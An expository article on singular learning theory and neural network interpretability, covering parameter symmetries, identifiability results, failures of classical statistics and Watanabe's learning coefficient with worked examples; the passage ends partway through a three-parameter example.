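# Singular learning theory and the set of low-loss solutions in neural network interpretability

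## The claim and the terms it needs

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed most of it from the late 1990s on. He was working on Bayesian statistics, and neural networks were one of his examples. Since 2023, a number of researchers have wanted to use the theory to work out what goes on inside a trained network. People usually study only the one parameter setting that training produces. These researchers argue that the surrounding region of settings that do nearly as well deserves study too, because its shape carries information about how the network computes.

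### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes the trained network as a single point in a space with one coordinate per weight.

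The network $f(x) = abx$ has two parameters, which are enough to show most of what matters here. It multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $a$. Suppose the training data are the input-output pairs (1, 1.1), (2, 2.1) and (3, 2.9). With $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the network outputs 1, 2 and 3, and its average squared error is 0.01. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, it outputs 2, 4 and 6, and its average squared error is about 4.7.

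To turn this into statistics, suppose that each observed output equals the network's output plus random noise from a bell curve with variance 1. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, set up regression networks this way. Every setting $w$ of the parameters then assigns a probability density to the observed data, and that density is the setting's likelihood. The loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over the $n$ examples:

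$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

For this model, it equals half the average squared error plus a constant. On the three data points, the likelihood of $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ is about 1,100 ($e^7$) times that of $(2, 1)$.

Bayesian learning does not pick a single setting. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over settings chosen before any data come in, and multiplies it by the likelihood. The result, rescaled to add up to one, is the posterior:

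$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}.$$

Settings with low loss get more posterior probability, and the preference sharpens as $n$ grows.

### Settings that no data can separate

Setting $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ also gives the outputs 1, 2 and 3, and it matches $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ on every other input. The likelihood contains $a$ and $b$ only through their product, so every data point multiplies the posterior of both settings by the same factor. More data therefore makes the estimate of $ab$ more precise but gives no information about how the product splits between $a$ and $b$. Only the prior can make one setting more probable than the other. If the prior on each parameter is a bell curve around zero with variance 1, it favours $(1, 1)$ over $(2, 0.5)$ by a factor of about 3.1, and the posterior keeps that ratio however many examples are added.

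The two settings have different weights but produce the same output for every input. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) defines the parameter-function map as the map that sends each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them. Here it sends $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ to the same function, $f(x) = x$.

With unlimited data, the best settings are the ones that compute the true function. The shape they form depends on that function, even though the network's formula stays the same. If the true slope is 1, they form the curve $ab = 1$. If the true slope is 0, they satisfy $ab = 0$, so $a$ or $b$ is zero, and they form two lines that cross at the origin.

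In practice, settings that are nearly best also matter. The low-loss set contains every setting whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum, either anywhere in parameter space or only near one trained setting. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the true slope is $c$, the loss exceeds its minimum by $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - c)^2$. A tolerance of 0.005 therefore includes every setting with $ab$ within 0.1 of the true slope. When the slope is 1, these settings form a thin strip around the curve $ab = 1$. When the slope is 0, they form a cross that is thickest near the centre. At $a = 2$, $b$ must be between −0.05 and 0.05, while at $a = 0.1$ it can be anywhere between −1 and 1.

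### Fisher information, regular models and singular models

Statisticians have a standard tool for asking how much a parameter matters. The Fisher information is a matrix that records how fast the model's predictions change, to second order, as each parameter moves. Its entries are averages of products of derivatives,

$$I_{ij}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, w)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, w)}{\partial w_j}\right],$$

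and at a setting that fits the truth exactly it equals the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If the matrix is invertible, every small straight step away from the setting changes the predictions at second order. If it is not, some direction exists in which they fail to change at that order. For $f(x) = abx$, again with inputs whose average square is 1, the matrix is

$$I(a, b) = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

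Its determinant is $a^2b^2 - (ab)^2 = 0$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so it is never invertible.

The central definition comes from Watanabe (2012), *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. A model is regular if the map from parameters to probability distributions is one-to-one and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, which for this kind of matrix is equivalent to being invertible. Any other model is singular. The one-parameter model $f(x) = cx$ is regular, while $f(x) = abx$ fails both conditions even though it can represent the same functions. Singularity therefore depends on how a model is parametrised, not on which functions it can express. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between more familiar models. The Fisher matrix of logistic regression is invertible as long as the inputs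 vary, while that of a small neural network is not invertible for a wide range of parameters.

The second condition can fail while the first holds. In the model $f(x) = a^3x$, different values of $a$ always give different functions, but the Fisher information is $9a^4$, which vanishes at $a = 0$. The literature can be confusing because it uses "regular" and "singular" in more than one sense. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, defines them relative to the distribution that generated the data, calling a case regular if there is one best setting and the loss curves upward from it in every direction. In that sense $a^3x$ is regular when the true slope is 1 and singular when it is 0, whereas under the 2012 definition it is singular whatever the true slope is.

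Singular models have degeneracy, meaning directions or paths in parameter space along which the loss stays flat or rises more slowly than a parabola. Some degeneracy is harmless. At $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ with true slope 1, adding 0.1 to both parameters raises the loss by about 0.022, while adding 0.1 to $a$ and subtracting 0.1 from $b$ raises it by only 0.00005. Along the curve $ab = 1$, the loss doesn't rise at all. Using the product $c = ab$ as the only parameter removes this degeneracy and leaves an ordinary regular model. Murfet and colleagues call such cases minimally singular.

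That repair fails at the origin, where the lines cross. With true slope 0, the excess loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2b^2$, and all its second derivatives are zero at $(0, 0)$. The Fisher matrix is therefore zero there, and counting only the directions detected by it would suggest that the model has no working parameters, even though moving diagonally away from the origin raises the loss. Classical statistics approximates the loss near its minimum by a quadratic bowl, but here the quadratic approximation is flat. The learning coefficient, the central quantity in Watanabe's theory of singular models (1999 to 2013), works in both cases because it measures how fast the volume of the low-loss set shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero.

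### What interpreters look for

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs. A typical product is a circuit, a set of network components with assigned roles that carries out an identified computation. For example, a circuit might use attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in a text to another, to keep track of which brackets are still open. Researchers check a component's role by intervening on it, most often through ablation, which removes or replaces the component's output to see how much the prediction depends on it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter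 Scale* (2026) compares a circuit to a machine's wiring diagram, and the geometry of the low-loss set to a measure of how far the machine's parts can move before it behaves differently.

### The claim in five steps

The case for studying that geometry is a chain, and a reader can accept some links and doubt others.

1. Neural networks are singular models.
2. The shape of the low-loss set governs which solutions learning favours.
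3. That shape reflects the network's internal structure.
4. Researchers can measure the shape in a real network.
5. The measurement tells an interpreter something that the single trained setting does not readily show.

Step 1 has to be proved separately for each architecture. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) asserts it for "virtually any architecture", and Watanabe's general reason is that layers and hidden variables make a model singular. A model counts as singular if the conditions fail at even one parameter setting, but an interpreter cares about the setting where training stopped, so *The Loss Kernel* also defines "singular" for individual settings. Singularity matters because, near the optimum of a regular model, the low-loss set is roughly an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks at a rate that depends only on the number of parameters. Two regular networks of the same size would therefore have the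 same rate even if they had learned entirely different things.

The difficulty of step 2 depends on what "learning" means. For Bayesian learning, step 2 is a mathematical statement about the posterior. *Patterning* (2026) states that when several algorithms reach equal loss, the learning coefficient determines which one the posterior favours. But researchers train large networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through parameter space, rather than by computing the posterior. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a central open question whether the geometry also predicts where gradient descent ends up. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, acknowledges this gap and proposes treating training as if it were Bayesian, deriving predictions, and checking them on networks trained in the ordinary way. Interpretability researchers may not need step 2 in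 full, because they can study the region around a trained setting of the parameters however training reached it.

The third step turns a theory of learning into a theory about mechanisms. Hoogland calls it "structural Bayesianism", the hypothesis that the geometry of the loss reflects the algorithms a model has learned, and illustrates it with a dead neuron. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input falls below a threshold. If a unit's input is always below it, the weights that carry its output onward multiply zero, so they can take any value without changing the function, and the unused part of the network becomes a flat direction in the loss. Similarly, in the running example, the settings $(0, 5)$ and $(5, 0)$ both compute the zero function, but the outer factor produces the zero in the first and the inner factor produces it in the second. The geometry distinguishes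 them because the flat direction runs along $b$ near $(0, 5)$ and along $a$ near $(5, 0)$.

These examples start with a structure and derive the geometry. An interpreter has to infer the structure from the geometry, and several structures might produce the same geometry. Some degeneracy also results from the architecture alone. Any setting of $f(x) = abx$ with a non-zero product lies on a curve of equivalent settings, whichever slope the network has learned, so finding that curve shows only that the network multiplies two numbers. The crossing is more informative because it appears only when the learned slope is zero.

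Measurement is difficult because nobody can draw a region in a space of a billion dimensions. *Dead Directions* states that Watanabe's framework contains the information about singular structure, "but not in coordinates the practitioner has". A subtler difficulty is that the theory's quantities are limits as the tolerance goes to zero, while any measurement uses a nonzero tolerance. Suppose the true slope is 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.005, the low-loss set contains every setting with $ab$ between −0.09 and 0.11, and it looks like the cross for slope zero. It separates into two curved strips only when the tolerance falls below 0.00005. Whether the coarse reading is a mistake or a sensible description of a network that does almost nothing depends on the purpose of the measurement.

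The word "readily" matters in step 5 because the weights and the data distribution together determine the loss at every nearby setting, so the geometry cannot contain anything that is absent from them. The claim is about how easily structure can be read, and Hoogland suggests that reading it from the geometry may prove more tractable than reading it directly from the weights or the network's internal activity. That isn't the case for $f(x) = abx$, where the structure is obvious from the two weights. It could be for a language model, but confirming it requires a mechanism already established by other means, and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* points out that a pretrained language model has no such mechanism known in advance.

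## Why one function has many parameter settings, from the results of the 1990s on

The redundancy in $f(x) = abx$ comes from multiplying two weights together. Larger networks have this kind of redundancy and several others. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, trace the general question to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who asked in 1990 which changes to a network's weights leave its function the same. Mathematicians call these changes symmetries. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) attributes a significant portion of the redundancy in modern models to these symmetries.

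### Swapping, flipping and rescaling units

Much of the early work concerns networks with a single hidden layer, which is a row of units between the input and the output. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, uses a version with one input, one output and $h$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

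Unit $i$ multiplies the input by an incoming weight $b_i$, adds a bias $c_i$ and applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The network multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight $a_i$, sums the products and adds an output bias $d$.

The order of a sum doesn't matter, so two units can exchange all their weights:

$$(a_i, b_i, c_i) \leftrightarrow (a_j, b_j, c_j).$$

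The hyperbolic tangent also satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so a unit can reverse the sign of everything it has:

$$(a_i, b_i, c_i) \to (-a_i, -b_i, -c_i).$$

The $h$ hidden units can be ordered in $h!$ ways, and each unit can have either of two signs, so one function has $2^h h!$ parameter settings. With ten hidden units, that is about 3.7 billion.

Most later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. It has no general sign flip, but multiplying its input by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies its output by $\lambda$. A ReLU unit can therefore trade incoming weight for outgoing weight:

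$$(a_i, b_i, c_i) \to (a_i/\lambda,\ \lambda b_i,\ \lambda c_i), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

For example, $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$ and $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 4)$ are the same function. In a deep network, Phuong and Lampert write this for a whole layer at once. If $W_l$ and $b_l$ are the weights and biases of layer $l$, the change is

$$W_l \to M W_l, \qquad b_l \to M b_l, \qquad W_{l+1} \to W_{l+1} M^{-1},$$

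where $M$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. If $M$ is a permutation matrix instead, the same formula swaps units.

Some ReLU networks have further equivalent parameter settings that no general rule produces. The networks $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-3) + 6$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3+x)$ agree for every $x$, even though the input to each ReLU has the opposite sign in the second network. They agree only because the slopes of the second network's two units cancel between −3 and 3.

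### Inserting a matrix between two linear maps

Rescaling is the most that a ReLU between two layers usually allows. Where nothing nonlinear separates two matrices, there is much more freedom. In an attention head, a value matrix $W_V$ compresses the model's internal vector at each text position into a shorter one, and an output matrix $W_O$ expands it again. Between the two, the head only takes weighted averages over positions, so its output depends on the matrices through the product $W_O W_V$. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) writes out the resulting symmetry. For any invertible matrix $S$,

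$$W_V \to S^{-1} W_V, \qquad W_O \to W_O S, \qquad (W_O S)(S^{-1} W_V) = W_O W_V.$$

Suppose the model's vectors have 512 entries and the head's have 64. Then $W_V$ is 64 by 512 and $W_O$ is 512 by 64, so together they have 65,536 parameters. The matrix $S$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free entries, which leaves 61,440 dimensions that affect the function. Counting the possible products gives the same answer, because the 512 by 512 matrices of rank 64 form a set of dimension 64 × (512 + 512 − 64) = 61,440.

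A head also has a query matrix and a key matrix, which determine how much each position attends to every other. The attention scores depend only on $W_Q W_K^\top$, so multiplying $W_Q$ on the right by an invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by its inverse transpose leaves them unchanged. This adds another 4,096 free dimensions. In a model of width 512 with eight heads of this size, the two kinds of freedom together account for about 6% of the dimensions of a layer's attention weights. Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged, as reordering hidden units does.

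The architecture can remove some of this freedom. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the example of rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by angles that grow with position in the text. The matrix $M$ must then commute with all of these rotations. If each of the 32 pairs in a 64-wide head rotates at a different speed, $M$ can only rotate and rescale within each pair, which leaves 64 free dimensions instead of 4,096. The value and output matrices keep all their freedom because the rotations don't apply to them.

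*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers models where several query heads share one key head. Rescaling the shared key preserves the function only if every query head in the group is rescaled by the same compensating factor. The paper leaves out the symmetries of normalization layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its size. These symmetries are only approximate because implementations add a small constant before dividing, so rescaling the vector doesn't cancel exactly.

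### When there are no other redundancies

Proving that a list of symmetries is complete is much harder than finding one symmetry, which takes one line of algebra. Héctor Sussmann proved completeness in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. As Farrugia-Roberts states the theorem, if neither of two such networks could compute its function with fewer units, they compute the same function exactly when swaps and sign flips turn one into the other. Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterised equivalent weights for one hidden layer with a quite general activation function. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, covered networks with several layers of tanh units, under conditions that typical weights meet. One condition rules out biases of equal magnitude within a layer, and another rules out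 certain simple fractions as ratios between weights.

The corresponding work on ReLU networks came only in 2020. Phuong and Lampert state in their abstract that permutation and scaling are the only function-preserving transformations when layer widths never increase, but the theorem they prove is narrower. It applies to such architectures with at least two units in every hidden layer and a single output, and it establishes that each has at least one network whose function determines its weights up to permutation and scaling. The weights are determined only among what they call general networks, a class that excludes degenerate cases but contains almost all weight settings. Other networks of the same architecture may have further equivalents.

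Phuong and Lampert's proof recovers a network's weights from the creases in its function. A ReLU unit creates a crease wherever its input crosses zero. With two-dimensional inputs, the creases of first-layer units are straight lines, and the crease of a later unit bends where it crosses an earlier one. The proof constructs a network in which enough later creases bend at each first-layer line to identify the layer it came from. Each line determines its unit's incoming weights up to scale. Phuong and Lampert then remove the first layer and repeat the argument on the rest.

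Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended this to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. Each such architecture has an open region of settings where the function determines the parameters up to permutation and scaling, even among all networks of that architecture. But they also constructed open regions where no unit can be removed and the parameters can still vary continuously, in ways other than scaling, without changing the function.

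A small example shows how a unit can be necessary and still have slack. Take one ReLU unit feeding another:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t) - (3 - t)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3) \quad \text{for every } t \le 3.$$

The first unit has a crease at $x = t$, but the second unit outputs zero until $x$ reaches 3, so the crease doesn't appear in the network's output. The crease can move without changing the function, as long as the second bias compensates. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) study such hidden creases and build networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers has no extra redundancy but the whole network does. They fully describe the set of equivalent settings only for three-layer networks with a bottleneck, at typical settings, and say that this set remains largely unknown for deeper ReLU networks.

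*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two sets of multi-head attention weights to define the same function. In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) claim that, for typical weights, head permutations and the two invertible matrices per head make up the whole symmetry group of a standard transformer. For neural networks in general, *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) still lists the existence and number of symmetries as open questions.

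### Networks with units to spare

Sussmann's theorem excludes networks that could do the same job with fewer units. He showed that a tanh network has a unit to spare exactly when at least one of these holds:

- $a_i = 0$. The unit is dead, so $b_i$ and $c_i$ can take any values.
- $b_i = 0$. The unit adds the constant $a_i\tanh(c_i)$, which the output bias could supply instead.
- $(b_i, c_i) = (b_j, c_j)$. The two units are duplicates, and only $a_i + a_j$ matters.
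- $(b_i, c_i) = (-b_j, -c_j)$. The two units are mirror images, and only $a_i - a_j$ matters.

Farrugia-Roberts worked out the full set of equivalent settings in these cases. One example is the function $\tanh(x)$. With one hidden unit, exactly two settings compute it, $(a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, -1, 0)$, both with $d = 0$, and they are isolated points.

Adding a second unit and leaving the first at $(1, 1, 0)$ gives two two-dimensional sheets of solutions. On one sheet, $a_2 = 0$ and $b_2$ and $c_2$ are free. On the other, $b_2 = 0$ and $a_2$ and $c_2$ are free, as long as $d = -a_2\tanh(c_2)$. The sheets meet along the line where $a_2$, $b_2$ and $d$ are all zero. Another line of solutions has $b = 1$ and $c = 0$ for both units, with outgoing weights that add up to 1.

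That last line lets the two units exchange roles along a continuous path. At the start, unit 1 computes $\tanh(x)$ and unit 2 is at $(0, 0, 0)$. First, $b_2$ rises from 0 to 1, which has no effect because $a_2 = 0$. Next, $a_1$ falls from 1 to 0 while $a_2$ rises from 0 to 1. Finally, $b_1$ falls to 0. The network computes $\tanh(x)$ throughout.

Farrugia-Roberts proved that if a tanh network of this kind has at least one spare unit, straight segments of this sort connect all its equivalent settings. If at least half the units are spare, seven segments are enough to connect any two settings, because the idle units make it possible to move all the working ones at once. Each idle unit with zero outgoing weight also adds two free dimensions, so if a network has 100 hidden units and the function needs 50, the set contains sheets with 100 dimensions in a space of 301. There are many such sheets,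 because any 50 of the units could be idle, and they meet as the two sheets for $\tanh(x)$ do.

Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of satisfying any of the four conditions, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that training doesn't draw weights at random and may favour simpler solutions. Weights that nearly satisfy a condition also matter. If a unit's outgoing weight is 0.001, for example, changing its incoming weight and bias can shift the network's output by at most 0.002, so the loss stays almost flat as either one varies. Farrugia-Roberts leaves open how often trained networks end up near such settings.

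### Copies and flat directions

Swaps and sign flips jump from one parameter setting to another, with no equivalent settings in between unless the network has a spare unit. Every copy has the same surroundings, so an interpreter needs to study only one. The copies also have little effect on the statistics. If the prior treats $N$ copies alike, they multiply the evidence (the likelihood averaged over the prior) by $N$. For the 3.7 billion copies of a ten-unit tanh network, this adds about 22 to the logarithm of the evidence, however much data there is. A model with only these discrete symmetries still counts as singular, because the parameter-function map isn't one-to-one, but a quadratic bowl can describe the loss around each copy.

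Rescaling and matrix insertion are continuous, so they create flat directions at the setting itself. Murfet and colleagues use the rescaling symmetry to show that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting. The number of lost dimensions depends on the architecture. Grillo and Montúfar show that a ReLU network's function can vary in as many independent directions as the network has parameters, minus one for each hidden unit. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, so its function can vary in 13 − 3 = 10 independent directions.

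These flat directions exist whatever the network has learned. Other flat directions come from dead, duplicated or hidden units and depend on the learned function. Researchers have since tried to use these to simplify networks.

### Settings that agree only on the training data

All the equivalences so far hold for every input, but two parameter settings can also match on a finite training set and differ on other inputs. Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and every training example has $x_1 = x_2$. Then only $w_1 + w_2$ affects the fit, so the settings (1, 1) and (2, 0) fit equally well. On the input (1, 0), however, they output 1 and 2. A single training example with $x_1 \ne x_2$ would distinguish them, but no number of examples with $x_1 = x_2$ would.

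*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens inside a network. One cause is linear dependence between the activations in a layer, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$. Another is linear dependence between the gradients passed back to a layer, which means that some changes in the layer's outputs have no effect further on.

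A third cause is ReLU units that are active on the same training examples. Suppose two units receive inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ that are either both positive or both negative on every example. We can replace $u_2$ with $u_2 + \epsilon u_1$ for some positive $\epsilon$, and lower the first unit's outgoing weight from $a_1$ to $a_1 - \epsilon a_2$. Where both units are active, their weighted sum is still $a_1u_1 + a_2u_2$, and on the other examples both still output zero. The sum would change on an input that activated only one of them.

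Bushnaq and colleagues raise a separate problem, which is that equal loss doesn't even guarantee equal outputs on the training data. For the points (1, 1.1), (2, 2.1) and (3, 2.9), the best slope is exactly 1, and slopes of 0.9 and 1.1 both give an average squared error of about 0.057. A set defined by its loss can therefore mix different functions, unless that loss is the best achievable. They propose measuring distance from the trained network's own outputs instead. If $w^*$ is the trained setting, their behavioural loss is

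$$L_B(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f_w(x_i) - f_{w^*}(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

It is zero only when the outputs match on every training example, but it doesn't measure differences on other inputs. The theorem in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) instead assumes that two networks agree throughout a region of inputs, and concludes that their weights match up to permutation and rescaling.

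### What fails in classical statistics

Statisticians usually rely on a theorem, asymptotic normality. With enough data, the best-fitting setting is distributed around the true setting $w_0$ in a bell curve with covariance $I(w_0)^{-1}/n$, and the posterior has the same shape. The theorem requires a single true setting and an invertible Fisher matrix $I(w_0)$. The model $f(x) = abx$ has neither, so its posterior spreads along the whole curve or cross of best settings, wherever the prior allows it.

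The Laplace approximation fails for the same reason. It estimates the evidence by treating the loss as a quadratic bowl:

$$\int \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw \;\approx\; \varphi(\hat w)\, e^{-nL_n(\hat w)} \left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det H}}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the best-fitting setting, $d$ is now the number of parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A flat direction makes $\det H$ zero, so the estimate becomes infinite. Murfet and colleagues also tried the approximation on only the last layers of small ReLU networks. Its prediction errors were at least ten times those of the other methods they compared.

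Keeping only the parts of the Laplace formula that grow with $n$ gives the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which statisticians use to choose between models. It scores each model by

$$nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{d}{2}\log n,$$

and a lower score is better. Every parameter costs the same, whether or not it changes the function. For the value and output matrices above, BIC charges for 65,536 parameters when only 61,440 dimensions matter. With a million examples, the overcharge is about 28,000. Murfet and colleagues note that on this criterion one should almost never choose a deep network, and that the argument is invalid because BIC applies only to regular models.

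Subtracting the known symmetries would correct the parameter count for the attention head, but not for every model. Take $f(x) = abx$ with true slope 0, inputs whose average square is 1, and a uniform prior on $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. If we ignore the noise in the data, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the prior average of $e^{-na^2b^2/2}$. It is about 2.72 for 10,000 examples and 4.66 for a million, a rise of 1.94. BIC predicts a rise of 4.61 with two parameters, and 2.30 if only the product $ab$ counts as a parameter, which is still too much. If the true slope is 1 and the prior is wide enough to include it, 2.30 is correct. The right penalty therefore depends on the function being learned as well as on the architecture, and Watanabe's theory of singular models gives a penalty that depends on both.

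## Watanabe's theory of singular models, 1999 to 2013

Watanabe's penalty depends on how much of parameter space fits the truth almost as well as the best setting does. He measures the fit of a setting $w$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution $q$ to the model:

$$K(w) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x, w)}\right].$$

This is the average loss at $w$ minus the average loss of the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the setting reproduces the true distribution. If no setting does, Watanabe replaces $q$ inside the logarithm with the best distribution the model can reach, so $K$ is still zero at the best settings. For $f(x) = abx$ with true slope $c$, $K$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - c)^2$, the excess loss used earlier.

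### The volume law

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the settings with $K(w) < \varepsilon$:

$$V(\varepsilon) = \int_{K(w) < \varepsilon} \varphi(w)\,dw.$$

With a uniform prior, this is the volume of the low-loss set at tolerance $\varepsilon$, as a fraction of the whole space. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

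for some constant $c$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and the integer $m$ is its multiplicity. When $m = 1$, cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 cuts the volume by a factor of $100^\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks slowly.

Four examples with two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, show what the numbers mean. The prior is uniform on the unit square $[0,1]^2$.

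| $K(w)$ | $V(\varepsilon)$ | $V(10^{-4})$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon/4$ | 0.0000785 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.01 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w_1^4$ | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$ | 0.056 | 1/2 | 2 |

The first low-loss set is a quarter of a disc with radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the next two are strips along an edge of the square. For $w_1^2w_2^2$, the condition is $w_1w_2 < s$, where $s = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $w_1$ is below $s$, any $w_2$ will do, which gives an area of $s$. If $w_1$ is above $s$, then $w_2$ must be below $s/w_1$, which adds

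$$\int_s^1 \frac{s}{w_1}\,dw_1 = s \log\frac{1}{s}.$$

At a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the low-loss set of $w_1^2w_2^2$ is roughly 700 times as large as that of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is a quarter disc. Most of the difference comes from having a flat line, since the single line in $w_1^2$ gives the exponent $\lambda = 1/2$ and a volume 127 times that of the quarter disc. Adding a second line that crosses the first doesn't change the exponent, but it adds a logarithmic factor that makes the volume 5.6 times larger here. A low $\lambda$ therefore doesn't imply that flat lines cross, because $w_1^4$ has a lower $\lambda$ without any crossing.

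The logarithm also makes the exponent hard to estimate from volumes. When the tolerance falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$, the volume for $w_1^2w_2^2$ falls by a factor of 7.1, whereas $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ alone would fall by a factor of 10. Estimating $\lambda$ from those two volumes would give about 0.43 instead of $1/2$.

A wide parabola can look like degeneracy too. At a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, $K = 0.01w_1^2$ and $K = w_1^4$ both have volume 0.1. At $10^{-8}$, the parabola's volume is 0.001 and the quartic's is 0.01, because curvature changes the constant $c$ while degeneracy changes the exponent. Murfet and colleagues use this distinction to criticise the common idea that networks generalize well when training finds a "flat" minimum, because researchers usually measure flatness by curvature.

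### Resolution of singularities

The volume is easy to work out when $K$ is a product of powers. Suppose there is one coordinate $u$ between 0 and 1, with $K = u^{2k}$ and prior density proportional to $u^h$. Then $K < \varepsilon$ means $u < \varepsilon^{1/2k}$, and

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon^{1/2k}} u^h\,du = \frac{\varepsilon^{(h+1)/2k}}{h+1}.$$

With several coordinates, each one that appears in $K$ has its own exponent $(h_j+1)/2k_j$. The smallest exponent dominates as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so it is $\lambda$. The number of coordinates that share it is $m$, and each one after the first adds a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

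Most functions $K$, including $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, are not products of powers. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that every analytic function, meaning one that a convergent power series describes near each point, becomes a product of powers in suitable new coordinates. This procedure, called resolution of singularities, generally requires several overlapping patches of coordinates, and $\lambda$ is the smallest exponent in any of them.

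The basic step is a blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of directions through it, much as polar coordinates do. For $K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, take the half of the square where $w_2 \le w_1$ and write $w_1 = u$ and $w_2 = uv$. The new coordinate $v$ is the slope of the line from the origin. Then

$$K = u^2(1 + v^2), \qquad dw_1\,dw_2 = u\,du\,dv.$$

The factor $1 + v^2$ stays between 1 and 2, so it affects only the constant. That leaves $u^2$ with density $u$, so $k = 1$, $h = 1$ and $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$. The other half of the square gives the same answer. In his 2012 paper, Watanabe uses this blow-up in $d$ dimensions, where the density is $u^{d-1}$, to prove that a regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$.

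The same paper works through an example from a neural network with three parameters,

$$K(a, b, c) = (ab + c)^2 + a^2b^4.$$

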